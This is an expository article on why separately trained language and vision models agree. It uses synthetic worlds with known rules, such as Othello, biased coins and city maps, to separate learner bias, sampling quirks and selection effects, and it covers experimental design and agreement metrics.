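# Synthetic worlds with known rules as tests of why independently trained models agree

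## Why separately trained models agree, and what a known world adds

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it can answer a question by continuing it. Companies and laboratories train such models separately, and the models often give the same answers. Their agreement does not necessarily confirm those answers, because the models may have learned from the same web pages, like witnesses who read the same newspaper. Researchers can investigate why models agree by training them on a synthetic world, which is a small domain, such as a board game, an invented grammar or a map of cities, whose rules or facts the researchers set themselves. They then know the right answer exactly and can check whether the models agree on it or on something else.

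Models often agree even when they are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for a common developer and similar size. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

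How much an agreement is worth depends on how far the errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this down for two models that judge the same claims. If the first accepts a false claim with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then the chance that both accept the same false claim is

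$$p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1p_2\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. If the better model erred only where the other did, both would be wrong on 5%, ten times as many, though each model's accuracy would be unchanged. Computing $\rho$ requires knowing which claims are false. Even then, $\rho$ doesn't explain why the errors coincide, because the same value could come from shared text, shared design, or questions with one very tempting wrong answer.

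### Othello as a small world

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) treats the board game Othello as a language. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and flips whatever it traps. Each of the other 60 squares is a word, and a game is a sentence of at most 60 words that lists the moves in order. The model receives only these sentences, with no description of the board.

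The model learns from the games by next-token prediction, the method behind most language models. (A token is a word or a piece of one; here it is a move.) The model receives the beginning of a game and assigns a probability to every possible next move. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the move that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the model approximates $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \cdots x_t)$, the probability of each next token given all the earlier ones, in the notation of Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. This training teaches the model to match its data, whether or not the data are true.

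Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. A researcher can repeat a training run by reusing the same seed and data, but changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model.

The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between input and output. Its activations for a given input are its representation of that input. To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a fact, such as whether a square holds a black disc, a white disc or none. Li and colleagues found that their best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares in a trained Othello model, against about 26% in an untrained one. The model had learned to encode the board even though its training sentences never mention it.

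### Four causes of agreement

From here on, "the world" means the rules of Othello. The data process is how someone generates games under those rules, such as random legal play or play by tournament experts. The sample is the finite set of games on which one model trains. If two trained models make the same prediction, there are four places to look for the reason.

Separately trained models may agree because they learn from the same world. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, an untrained model proposed illegal Othello moves 93.29% of the time. After training on 20 million random games, the rate was 0.01%. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different model designs on the same kind of data, and all seven ended with rates below 0.1%. Models this accurate must agree almost entirely about which moves are legal, because the same rules determine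 the correct answer for all of them.

A selection effect is a pattern that the data process adds to the rules and that recurs in every sample. Tournament Othello players, for example, avoid many legal moves because they are bad. Two models trained on separate sets of tournament games would both learn to expect the players' favourite openings, and more tournament games would only reinforce that expectation. Their predictions could be excellent forecasts of expert play but would be wrong in the same way about which moves Othello allows. Li and colleagues created an extreme selection effect for another purpose. To rule out memorisation, which means reproducing particular training games instead of the process that generated them, they removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data. The model still chose legal moves in all but 0.02% of cases.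 Yet any model trained on those games should learn to treat C5 as an impossible opening. A test that checks only whether the model's top choice is legal would not detect this error, because the other three openings are legal.

Chance produces sampling quirks: patterns in one finite sample that would not recur in a fresh one. Under random play each first move should open a quarter of the games. In 2,000 games that means 500 apiece, give or take about 20, so one opening may well turn up 530 times, and two models trained on those 2,000 games would both lean slightly towards it. Later in the game the quirks get much larger. Most sequences of moves occur only once in so small a sample, with a single continuation where the rules may allow ten. Yuan and Søgaard give a sense of how much room this leaves. A model of the GPT-2 design, trained from scratch, made 49.2% illegal moves after 2,000 random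 games and 26.8% after 20,000. (An illegal-move rate doesn't by itself tell anyone whether two models make the *same* illegal moves, so this is the room for shared quirks and not a count of them.)

The remaining cause is learner bias, an error that comes from the architecture or the training method and recurs whatever the sample. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network to predict Othello moves, then briefly trained them on small new tasks whose answers depended on the board. All five tended to lump together different boards that allowed the same legal next moves. When the researchers taught a model to output the whole board, it often misplaced discs, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. Rofin and colleagues trace this to next-token prediction itself. A disc with no bearing on the next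 move gets no direct training signal from that move, only indirect signals from later moves that it will affect and from weights that the model reuses at every point in the game. Training on more games should not fix this, and changing the architecture did not. The agreement among the five architectures is therefore not evidence that they represent the board correctly.

The effect of a training set's size is easy to confuse with the effect of its content. Li and colleagues' model trained on tournament games made illegal moves 5.17% of the time, hundreds of times the rate of their model trained on random games. But the tournament set held about 140,000 games and the random set 20 million. When Yuan and Søgaard trained the GPT-2 architecture on 20,000 games of either kind, the tournament version made *fewer* illegal moves (17.7% against 26.8%). They tested each version on games from its own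 source, so the comparison isn't clean, but sample size looks like a better explanation than the experts' habits.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Papers on this subject call models "independently trained" when they come from separate training runs. Two such models may still have learned from many of the same documents.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about separately trained models. It proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the reality that produced the data.

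As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They scored each pair of models by how often a picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

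They suggest three mechanisms. The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so models that must do more have fewer solutions available. The capacity hypothesis is that, if a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to reach it. The simplicity bias hypothesis is that networks favour simple fits to their data, and larger networks do so more strongly, so they end up with the same simple fit.

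None of these mechanisms requires the common solution to be true. Each pushes models towards a common way of fitting what they were trained on, and simplicity bias is a property of the learner, which leads to the truth only if the world is simple as well. (Huh and colleagues make that assumption openly, on the ground that the laws of nature seem to be simple.) Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. They imagine a world of discrete events in which every event has exactly one observation in each medium, and every observation exactly one event. A network that learns to tell which observations tend to occur together will then give two observations $a$ and $b$ a similarity of

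$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

up to a constant, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would have it. Pictures and words yield the same numbers because the one-to-one correspondence preserves probabilities. Real observation does not work like that, since people photograph and describe some events far more readily than others. If photographers and writers share the same preferences, a vision model and a language model could still converge, but on the statistics of what people choose to record.

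A newer proof, in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), rests on a comparable condition. It covers networks that learn by predicting one view of a thing from another. Two such networks reach the same solution, up to a rotation, if their inputs render the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. The proof does not establish whether web data meet this condition.

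*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. The modest reading is that models converge on the structure that generates their observations, while the strong reading is that they recover the structure of reality. In terms of worlds and data processes, the structure in the modest reading includes both the world and every selection effect in the process that turns it into data. A model trained on expert Othello games could therefore satisfy the modest reading perfectly without learning that bad moves are legal.

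### Why web data cannot settle the question

Evidence from existing models tends to fit several explanations of why they agree. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that even untrained vision networks share structure well above chance when they process the same images, though this structure differs strongly from what trained networks share. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three language models of one design resembled each other more than any of them resembled a model of another design. The researchers thought most of their results fit shared training-data statistics better than a universal abstraction, but said they lacked the data to decide. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider literature and reports a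 general trend towards similarity, though its extent is still uncertain and depends on the measure used.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), who favour the hypothesis, compared 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They rotated one model's representations to fit another's, then measured whether the step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", pointed the same way in both. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, average agreement was 0.91 for pairs of language models and 0.49 for a vision model paired with a language model. But in an appendix they acknowledge that most of their language models draw on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia, and that completely independent training data is unattainable at this scale. They write that separating shared data from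 shared world structure "remains an open question".

They offer three reasons to think that shared data do not fully explain the agreement, but each supports that conclusion only partly. Vision and language models learn from different media, so they have few training examples in common, but pictures and text on the web come from the same people, with the same interests, so a selection effect can influence both. Models with quite different training sets are also similar. For example, the similarity is 0.38 between a model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and one trained on captioned images from the web. This makes verbatim overlap a less likely explanation, but common habits of photography could still explain the similarity. Untrained networks show almost no agreement in direction, which rules out architecture acting alone but not a learner bias that emerges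 during training, as the one in Othello does.

### What a known world adds

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) describes the world, the data and the model in real settings as "entangled and costly to vary independently". Researchers can vary each one separately when they write the process that generates the data themselves.

A known world gives researchers an exact right answer to compare models against. If a program plays Othello by choosing uniformly at random among $n$ legal moves, each move has probability $1/n$. These true probabilities, computed from the known data process, are the exact predictor. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a model trained on random legal play as learning this uniform distribution. Suppose two models both give the opening C5 a probability of 30%. The exact predictor gives 25%, so both models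 are wrong by five percentage points. On web text, where the true probabilities are unknown, their agreement would look reassuring.

Writing down the exact predictor requires knowing how the games were generated as well as the rules. Li and colleagues describe their random games as a uniform draw from all complete games. Taken literally, this makes a move more probable the more ways the game can continue after it, so $1/n$ would no longer be correct. For tournament games, nobody can write down the exact predictor. A researcher can check whether a move is legal, but not whether a model gives it the right probability.

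A known process can also generate as many new games as needed, so two models can train on separate samples with no game in common. A quirk of one sample will then appear in the other only by coincidence. The large models, by contrast, have all trained on much of the same web text.

Control over the experiment matters most for telling the causes apart. The experimenter can keep the rules and replace random play with expert play, or keep the games and change the seed or the architecture. Park's world consists of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, and the data come from seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities. The models receive only code numbers for the cities and the answers to the questions, never a coordinate, so Park can change the tasks while keeping the map the same, use probes to see how well each model has reconstructed the map, and test the multitask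 mechanism directly. Separating all four causes takes more than one such change, and therefore a grid of training runs.

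## Designing the training runs

The experimenter first chooses a world and a data process, then trains a full grid of models, varying the training sample, seed and architecture independently. They score every model against the exact predictor and against the other models. Published experiments tend to do only some of this.

### Choosing a world

The main requirement is that the experimenter can compute the exact predictor in every context (the beginning of a sequence, such as the first six moves of a game). *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) builds a series of worlds that meet this requirement. In the simplest, each sequence records the tosses of one coin, which comes up 1 with probability either 0.2 or 0.8. The model receives the tosses but not the coin's bias. Before the first toss, the two coins are equally likely. After a single 1, the odds are four to one in favour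 of the 0.8 coin, so the probability of another 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. No other prediction does better on average, even though neither coin has a bias of 0.68.

Such a world lets researchers calculate in advance what a model should gain from its data. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer (the network design behind most language models) on the two coins and another on coins with biases drawn evenly between 0 and 1, then tested both on tosses of the two coins. They measured loss in bits, where a model that gives probability $q$ to the actual next token has a loss of $-\log_2 q$. Over 256 predictions, the model trained on the two coins had a loss 2.293 bits lower than the other model, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the exact predictors for the two kinds of data. The experiment compared models with exact predictors and did not measure agreement between models.

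In Park's map world, by contrast, the cities' coordinates determine the answer to every question, so the only randomness is in which cities the questions mention. The sampling quirks are mostly gaps, such as a pair of cities that appeared together in one model's training questions but not in another's.

A world can also be too easy. Two models that both predict perfectly agree on everything, so the experimenter can't learn from them why models share errors. The experimenter needs contexts that models sometimes get wrong, and it helps if some contexts occur five times in a sample and others thousands of times. Random Othello provides this range automatically because every game starts from the same position and hardly any two games share their first twenty moves.

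### Drawing the samples

Next, the experimenter draws several samples of equal size from the data process, with no example in common, and trains several models on each. Only models trained on the same sample should then share its quirks. The minimum would be one sample shared by several models and a handful of others used by one model each, but the shared sample may be unusual, so it's safer to train several models on every sample.

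In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) used credit and census records to train groups of two or three classifiers, either on one fixed sample or on disjoint samples of the same size. They averaged the results over five samples with five training runs each. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, but the fixed sample generally produced more people whom every classifier in the group got wrong, relative to the number that the error rates alone would predict. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. Because the classifiers in a group predicted different things, such as a person's employment and their health insurance, the experiment measures whether failures coincide but not whether models agree on a single answer. It also has no exact predictor, because nobody knows the true probabilities for real people.

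Resampling one dataset is a poor substitute for drawing separate samples. The bootstrap, a common method, draws each training set at random from one original set and allows repeats. Each set leaves out about 37% of the original examples, and any two share about 40% of the originals. Quirks of the original set also tend to carry over to all of them. Splitting a small dataset into disjoint halves causes the opposite problem, because an excess of some pattern in one half means a shortage in the other. A program that generates new examples avoids both problems if the world allows far more examples than the samples use.

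### Varying the seed and the architecture

The training runs should vary the seed separately from the data, because a new seed can change a model's answers nearly as much as new data can. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of their data, only in the data itself (two disjoint halves), or in both data and starting weights. Networks that learned from the same pictures agreed only slightly more often than networks that learned from different ones. In all four cases, two networks disagreed on about the same share of test pictures as one network got wrong.

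Because the disagreement rate nearly equals the error rate, at least about half of each network's errors must be on pictures that the other also gets wrong, even if they share no training pictures. If the two networks never erred on the same picture, they would disagree on twice as many pictures as either gets wrong. Learner bias could explain these shared errors, but so could blurry pictures and doubtful labels. Jiang and colleagues had no exact predictor to separate these explanations, and they did not pair different architectures.

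The size of the seed effect depends on the training method. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained 101 models on medical images and measured how many of an image's nearest neighbours two models had in common. Two models that were trained to predict diagnostic labels for chest X-rays, and differed only in their seed, shared between 6% and 10% of neighbours. With four other training methods, the figure was between 41% and 80%. For one of these methods, the researchers compared models trained on separate groups of patients and found that changing the patients reduced agreement less than changing the seed. If they had used each group only once, each time with a new seed, they would have attributed both effects to the patients. Real X-rays have no exact predictor either, so the study cannot determine whether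 the structure the models share is right or wrong.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of language models trained on the same 200 million tokens had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. These figures are rough because each condition had only five models, but either source of randomness alone seems to produce most of the variation. For most purposes, each run therefore needs only one seed to set both the starting weights and the data order.

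The experimenter should also save each model at several points in its training, because a single comparison at the end would miss earlier changes in how closely the models agree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models with different seeds first converged sharply, then diverged, and then slowly converged again. The smaller models never completed the last phase. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two image generators, trained on disjoint sets of 2,048 faces, that produced nearly identical pictures until they began to memorise.

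The last thing to vary is architecture. In another of Feder and Urbanke's worlds, each token stands for a pair of hidden symbols, under a code that changes with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's expected loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the code and all the probabilities. Measured against the same baseline, two runs of a two-layer transformer were 0.143 and 0.134 bits higher, close to the 0.124 of a method that ignores the pairs altogether. The two runs had similar losses because neither made full use of the structure. Eight-layer models came within 0.003 bits of the exact predictor, but they also trained on four times as many sequences, so depth alone may not explain the improvement. Park used three seeds for each training condition but only one architecture, and notes that a full test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would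 also have to vary the architecture.

### Splitting the error

With the grid complete, the experimenter can calculate how much of the models' shared error comes from the sample and how much from the learner. Take one context and one possible continuation. Let $p$ be its true probability, from the exact predictor, and let $f(S,R)$ be the probability that a model gives it after training on sample $S$ with seed $R$. Average $f$ over all the samples and seeds that could have come up. The gap between this average and $p$ is the learner bias, $b$. Now keep the sample fixed and average over seeds only. The gap between this narrower average and the overall one is the deviation due to the sample, $d(S)$. Whatever is left is the deviation due to the seed, $e(S,R)$:

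$$f(S,R) - p \;=\; b + d(S) + e(S,R).$$

This holds by definition. The sample deviation averages to zero over samples, and the seed deviation averages to zero over seeds for any given sample.

To measure how far two models err together, multiply their errors. The product is positive when both err in the same direction. For two models of one architecture, with the same sample and independent seeds $R$ and $R'$, most of the terms average to zero, which leaves

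$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b+d(S)+e(S,R))\,(b+d(S)+e(S,R'))\big] \;=\; b^2 + V_{\text{sample}},$$

where $V_{\text{sample}}$ is the variance of $d(S)$. For separate samples $S$ and $S'$, the sample deviations are independent too, and the expected product is only $b^2$. Subtracting one average from the other gives the contribution of sampling quirks.

Suppose the average product of two models' errors is 20 squared percentage points when they train on the same sample and 9 when they train on separate samples, while a single model's mean squared error is 30. The learner bias is then 3 percentage points in size, the square root of 9. Sampling quirks contribute 11 squared percentage points to the mean squared error (20 − 9), and the seed contributes the remaining 10 (30 − 20).

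The experimenter should multiply errors from pairs of models within each context, then average the products across contexts. Averaging the errors across contexts first could let a learner's overestimates in some contexts cancel its underestimates in others. Averaging all the models' errors within a context and squaring the result would suggest some bias even where there was none, because with ten independent models the squared average still contains a tenth of a single model's variance.

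In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) split the variance of image classifiers in this way. They trained 100 networks at each width, pairing each of ten samples with each of ten seeds. As the networks grew wider, the variance due to the seed eventually fell, while the variance due to the sample levelled off. The samples overlapped because they were bootstrap sets. The study measured how much individual models' predictions varied, but did not measure shared errors.

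Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show how this two-way split can mislead. They analysed a simple model whose error shoots up when it is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. If the calculation separates out the sample first, as above, the whole spike looks like an effect of the starting weights. If it separates out the weights first, the spike looks like an effect of the sample. In fact it comes from particular combinations of the two. Their solution is to give the combinations a term of their own, $V_{\text{both}}$. An experimenter who reuses the same seeds on every sample can estimate all the terms:

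| Pair of models, same architecture | Expected product of errors |
|---|---|
| Same sample, different seeds | $b^2 + V_{\text{sample}}$ |
| Separate samples, same seed | $b^2 + V_{\text{seed}}$ |
| Separate samples, different seeds | $b^2$ |
| One model with itself | $b^2 + V_{\text{sample}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{both}}$ |

In the numerical example, the 10 attributed to the seed is the sum of $V_{\text{seed}}$ and $V_{\text{both}}$.

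For two models of different architectures, A and B, the product on separate samples averages $b_A b_B$. It is zero if either learner is unbiased, and negative if one overestimates where the other underestimates. On a shared sample the average is

$$b_A b_B + \operatorname{Cov}\big(d_A(S),\, d_B(S)\big),$$

where the covariance measures how far the two architectures respond alike to the same quirks. If $b_A b_B$ stays large and positive across very different architectures, the bias probably comes from something they have in common, such as training by next-token prediction. Changing the architecture again won't remove it, so the experimenter would have to change the training method.

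The same quantities determine how much a committee of models can help. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) gives a formula due to Ueda and Nakano for the expected squared error of an average of $n$ models. Leaving out noise in the answers themselves, it is

$$b^2 + \tfrac{1}{n}V + \tfrac{n-1}{n}C,$$

where $V$ is one model's total variance and $C$ is the covariance between two models. If all $n$ models train on one sample with different seeds, $C$ equals $V_{\text{sample}}$, and no number of models can reduce the error below $b^2 + V_{\text{sample}}$. With separate samples and seeds $C$ is zero, and a large committee gets rid of everything except the bias.

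### A worked example

Suppose that a context has two possible continuations with true probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that each model answers with whichever was more common in its sample. The right answer is the likelier continuation. If the context occurs five times in a sample, the model is right when that continuation came up three, four or five times, which has probability

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.683.$$

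Models that train on the same sample always agree in this example, because they count the same five occurrences. Their agreement is little evidence that they are right, since they are all wrong together 31.7% of the time. Two models with separate samples agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.683^2 + 0.317^2 \approx 0.567$. Increasing the number of occurrences to 101 raises each model's accuracy to about 98% and the agreement between models with separate samples to about 96%.

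Suppose the learner is now biased because its architecture causes it to mix up this context with a similar one, so it always overstates the share of the less likely continuation by 15 percentage points. It then gives the right answer only if the more likely continuation makes up more than 65% of the occurrences in its sample.

| Learner | Occurrences per sample | Right | Agreement on one sample | Agreement on separate samples | Both wrong on separate samples |
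|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 5 | 68.3% | 100% | 56.7% | 10.1% |
| Unbiased | 101 | 98% | 100% | 96% | 0.04% |
| Biased | 5 | 33.7% | 100% | 55.3% | 44.0% |
| Biased | 101 | 16% | 100% | 73% | 71% |
| Biased | 1,001 | 0.06% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With five occurrences, agreement between models trained on separate samples is almost the same for both learners, although one is right twice as often as the other. With 1,001 occurrences, the biased models agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer. Separate samples remove only the effects of quirks in a shared sample, so only a comparison with the truth, or with an architecture that lacks the bias, can reveal the mistake.

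The example also shows why the decomposition suits probabilities better than chosen answers. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the product of two models' errors averages 0.101 for the unbiased learner with five occurrences and separate samples. Under the formula, this would count as squared bias, but it is only the rate at which two models with a 31.7% error rate are both wrong by chance. If each model instead reports the share it counted, its average prediction is exactly 0.6, and the product averages zero on separate samples. When both models learn from the same sample, the product averages $0.6 \times 0.4 / 5 = 0.048$, all of it due to quirks. Neal and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scores have no such clean decomposition.

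### Two targets for selection effects

The exact predictor includes every selection effect, so a model that learns to expect experts' favourite openings scores well against it. To detect the selection effect, the experimenter also has to score the model against the world. Let $r$ be the answer that the world's rules support, while $p$ is still the exact predictor's answer. A model's distance from the rules then has two parts:

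$$f - r = (f - p) + (p - r).$$

The term $p - r$ is the selection effect, and it is the same for every sample, seed and architecture. If the experimenter scored models against the rules alone, the product of errors on separate samples would average $(b + p - r)^2$, and the experimenter could not distinguish a selection effect from a learner bias. Scoring against the exact predictor alone would hide the selection effect.

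After training on Li and colleagues' Othello games without C5 openings, for example, a model that never expects C5 matches the exact predictor but not the rules. (Othello's rules settle only which moves are legal. To score probabilities against them, the experimenter needs a reference such as uniform random play.)

Tournament games have no computable exact predictor, but a program can imitate a player's preference. For example, it could take a corner nine times out of ten when one is available, and otherwise pick evenly among the other legal moves. With one corner and nine other moves available, the exact predictor gives the corner 90% and each other move about 1.1%, compared with 10% for every move under uniform random play. The experimenter can train some models on these games and others on uniform random games, then test both groups on the same positions. Models trained on separate samples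 of the corner-preferring games should agree closely with one another about the corner, and differ from the models trained on random play by a margin the experimenter can calculate beforehand.

The two groups also need samples of equal size. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a chess model trained on 16 million human games, 120 times as many as in the human Othello set, to avoid the shortage of data in that set.

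### Planting a quirk

If models trained on the same sample share no more errors than models trained on separate samples, the samples may have no quirks that cause shared errors, or the measurement may not be sensitive enough to detect them. To find out which, the experimenter can plant a quirk in one sample. They pick some contexts at random, add several copies of each with an unlikely continuation to that sample only, and remove the same number of ordinary examples to keep its size constant. Models trained on this sample should share the planted error, and the others should lack it. If the comparison doesn't detect the planted error, its failure to find natural quirks is weak evidence that there are none.

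Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used this sort of control on a large scale in *Hubble*, a study of memorisation. They trained language models in pairs, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with inserted passages, including invented biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model reproduces a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it appeared often, and random assignment helps separate these causes. They also removed 7,540 documents that already matched a passage, so that the number of copies would be accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set of 100 billion tokens and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

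Wei and colleagues found that a passage repeated a given number of times left a stronger trace when the training set was smaller than when it had 500 billion tokens. The effect of a planted quirk therefore depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the sample, so the experimenter should plant quirks at several doses and repeat this at each sample size. The weakest dose that shows up as a shared error indicates how small a natural quirk the comparison could detect. Wei and colleagues did not compare separate samples, because their smaller training set is part of the larger one, and they had no exact predictor for web text beyond the planted passages.

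Planting the same change in every sample imitates a selection effect. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes an image classifier trained to tell animals from objects, using data from a process that mislabelled 30% of cats as objects. The classifier then labelled about 30% of cats in new pictures as objects. A fresh sample from that process would contain the same fault, so training models on separate samples would not remove it.

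### What more data does

In the worked example, more data made the unbiased models agree. Bayesian statistics gives a general reason to expect this. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible explanations and a prior probability for each. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that explanation, then rescales the results to sum to one to get the posterior probabilities.

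Suppose one explanation of a context gives the first continuation probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, while another explanation reverses these probabilities. Each occurrence of the first continuation multiplies the odds for the first explanation by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each occurrence of the second divides them by 1.5. If the explanations start out equally likely, a sample with three of the first continuation and two of the second gives odds of 1.5 to 1. A sample with 61 and 40 gives odds of $1.5^{21}$, or about 5,000 to 1. Two learners with separate samples of that size would almost certainly favour the same explanation, even if their priors were rather different.

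In general, after $n$ examples the logarithm of the odds for explanation $q_1$ over $q_2$ grows roughly as

$$n\,\big[D(p\,\|\,q_2) - D(p\,\|\,q_1)\big], \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q$ matches the true probabilities $p$ and grows as the fit gets worse. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, for a finite set of explanations, the posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest divergence if all the divergences are finite, one explanation is strictly closest, and the prior rules none out. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* applies the argument to neural networks and concludes that more data makes sufficiently flexible models learn the same function, and therefore similar representations.

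*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proved that two models can make almost identical predictions and still have dissimilar representations. The theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* avoids this problem by assuming that the best solution is unique up to a rotation. It also assumes that training has reached the optimum for unlimited data, where the quirks of a particular sample have no effect. An experiment with finite samples therefore has to measure predictions and representations separately.

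The argument holds even if the correct explanation is not among the candidates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed for a much wider class of problems that the posterior still settles near the candidate closest to the correct explanation. Learners with the same limitation will then agree on a wrong function. Feder and Urbanke produced an example by training a transformer on sequences in which two symbols changed independently, then testing it on sequences with shuffled labels, where that independence no longer held. They calculated that a Bayesian learner that assumed independence would have an excess loss of 2.237 bits per token, however long the sequence became. The transformer's excess loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309 bits per token. Learners with different limitations can diverge. *An Information-Geometric View* includes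 a proof that models of unequal flexibility learn distinct representations, and that the separation grows with the amount of data.

Even a learner with no limitations converges on the process that generated its data, which may differ from the world. *Foundations of Bayesian Learning from Synthetic Data* (2020) makes this point about researchers who learn from synthetic records instead of real ones. Their posterior approaches the process that generated the records as these accumulate, whether or not that process matches the original population. Suppose the rules of a game gave the first continuation a probability of 0.6, but the players who supplied the data disliked it and chose it only 40% of the time. A sample of 101 occurrences would then typically produce odds of thousands to one in favour of the wrong explanation of the rules. Separately trained models would increasingly agree on that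 explanation as their samples grew.

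## Measuring agreement and setting baselines

The agreement figures in the worked example counted matching answers. Researchers have several other ways to compare two models, but each leaves out some information. They also need baselines, because models that have learned nothing in common can still get a high similarity score.

### Comparing outputs

The simplest measure of output agreement is the share of contexts in which two models have the same top answer. It ignores how confident each model is and is of little use when several answers are equally likely. When Othello moves are chosen uniformly at random and ten are legal, the exact predictor gives each move 10%, so a nearly perfect model's top choice depends on tiny errors in its probabilities. Two such models with unrelated errors would choose the same move only about one time in ten.

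A distance between the whole predicted distributions avoids this problem. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, the Hellinger distance is

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}.$$

The Hellinger distance between two models' predicted distributions is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no possible continuation in common. Suppose there are two continuations, and the models give the first one probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their top answers differ, but the distance is only 0.14. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.99, the top answers match, but the distance is 0.41.

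The Kullback–Leibler divergence also compares whole distributions, but it becomes infinite if one model gives zero probability to something the other allows. For example, a model that has learned Othello perfectly from games without C5 openings gives each of the other three openings a probability of 1/3, while a model trained on all games gives each of the four 1/4. The divergence of the first model from the second is infinite, but their Hellinger distance is 0.37. But Hellinger distance has no direction, so it can't show whether two models err on the same side of the truth, as the products of errors in the decomposition do.

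Shared errors need a correction for chance, because accurate models match on most questions simply by being right. If $o$ is the observed rate of matching answers and $c$ is the rate expected from independent errors, a corrected score is

$$\kappa = \frac{o - c}{1 - c}, \qquad c = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the models' accuracies and $m$ is the number of wrong options per question. (The score has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two human raters.) With three wrong options, two models that are each right 90% of the time should match on 81.3% of questions by chance. If they match on 87%, $\kappa$ is 0.30. On questions that both models get wrong, $c$ is simply $1/m$, so the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for language models corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 0.4.

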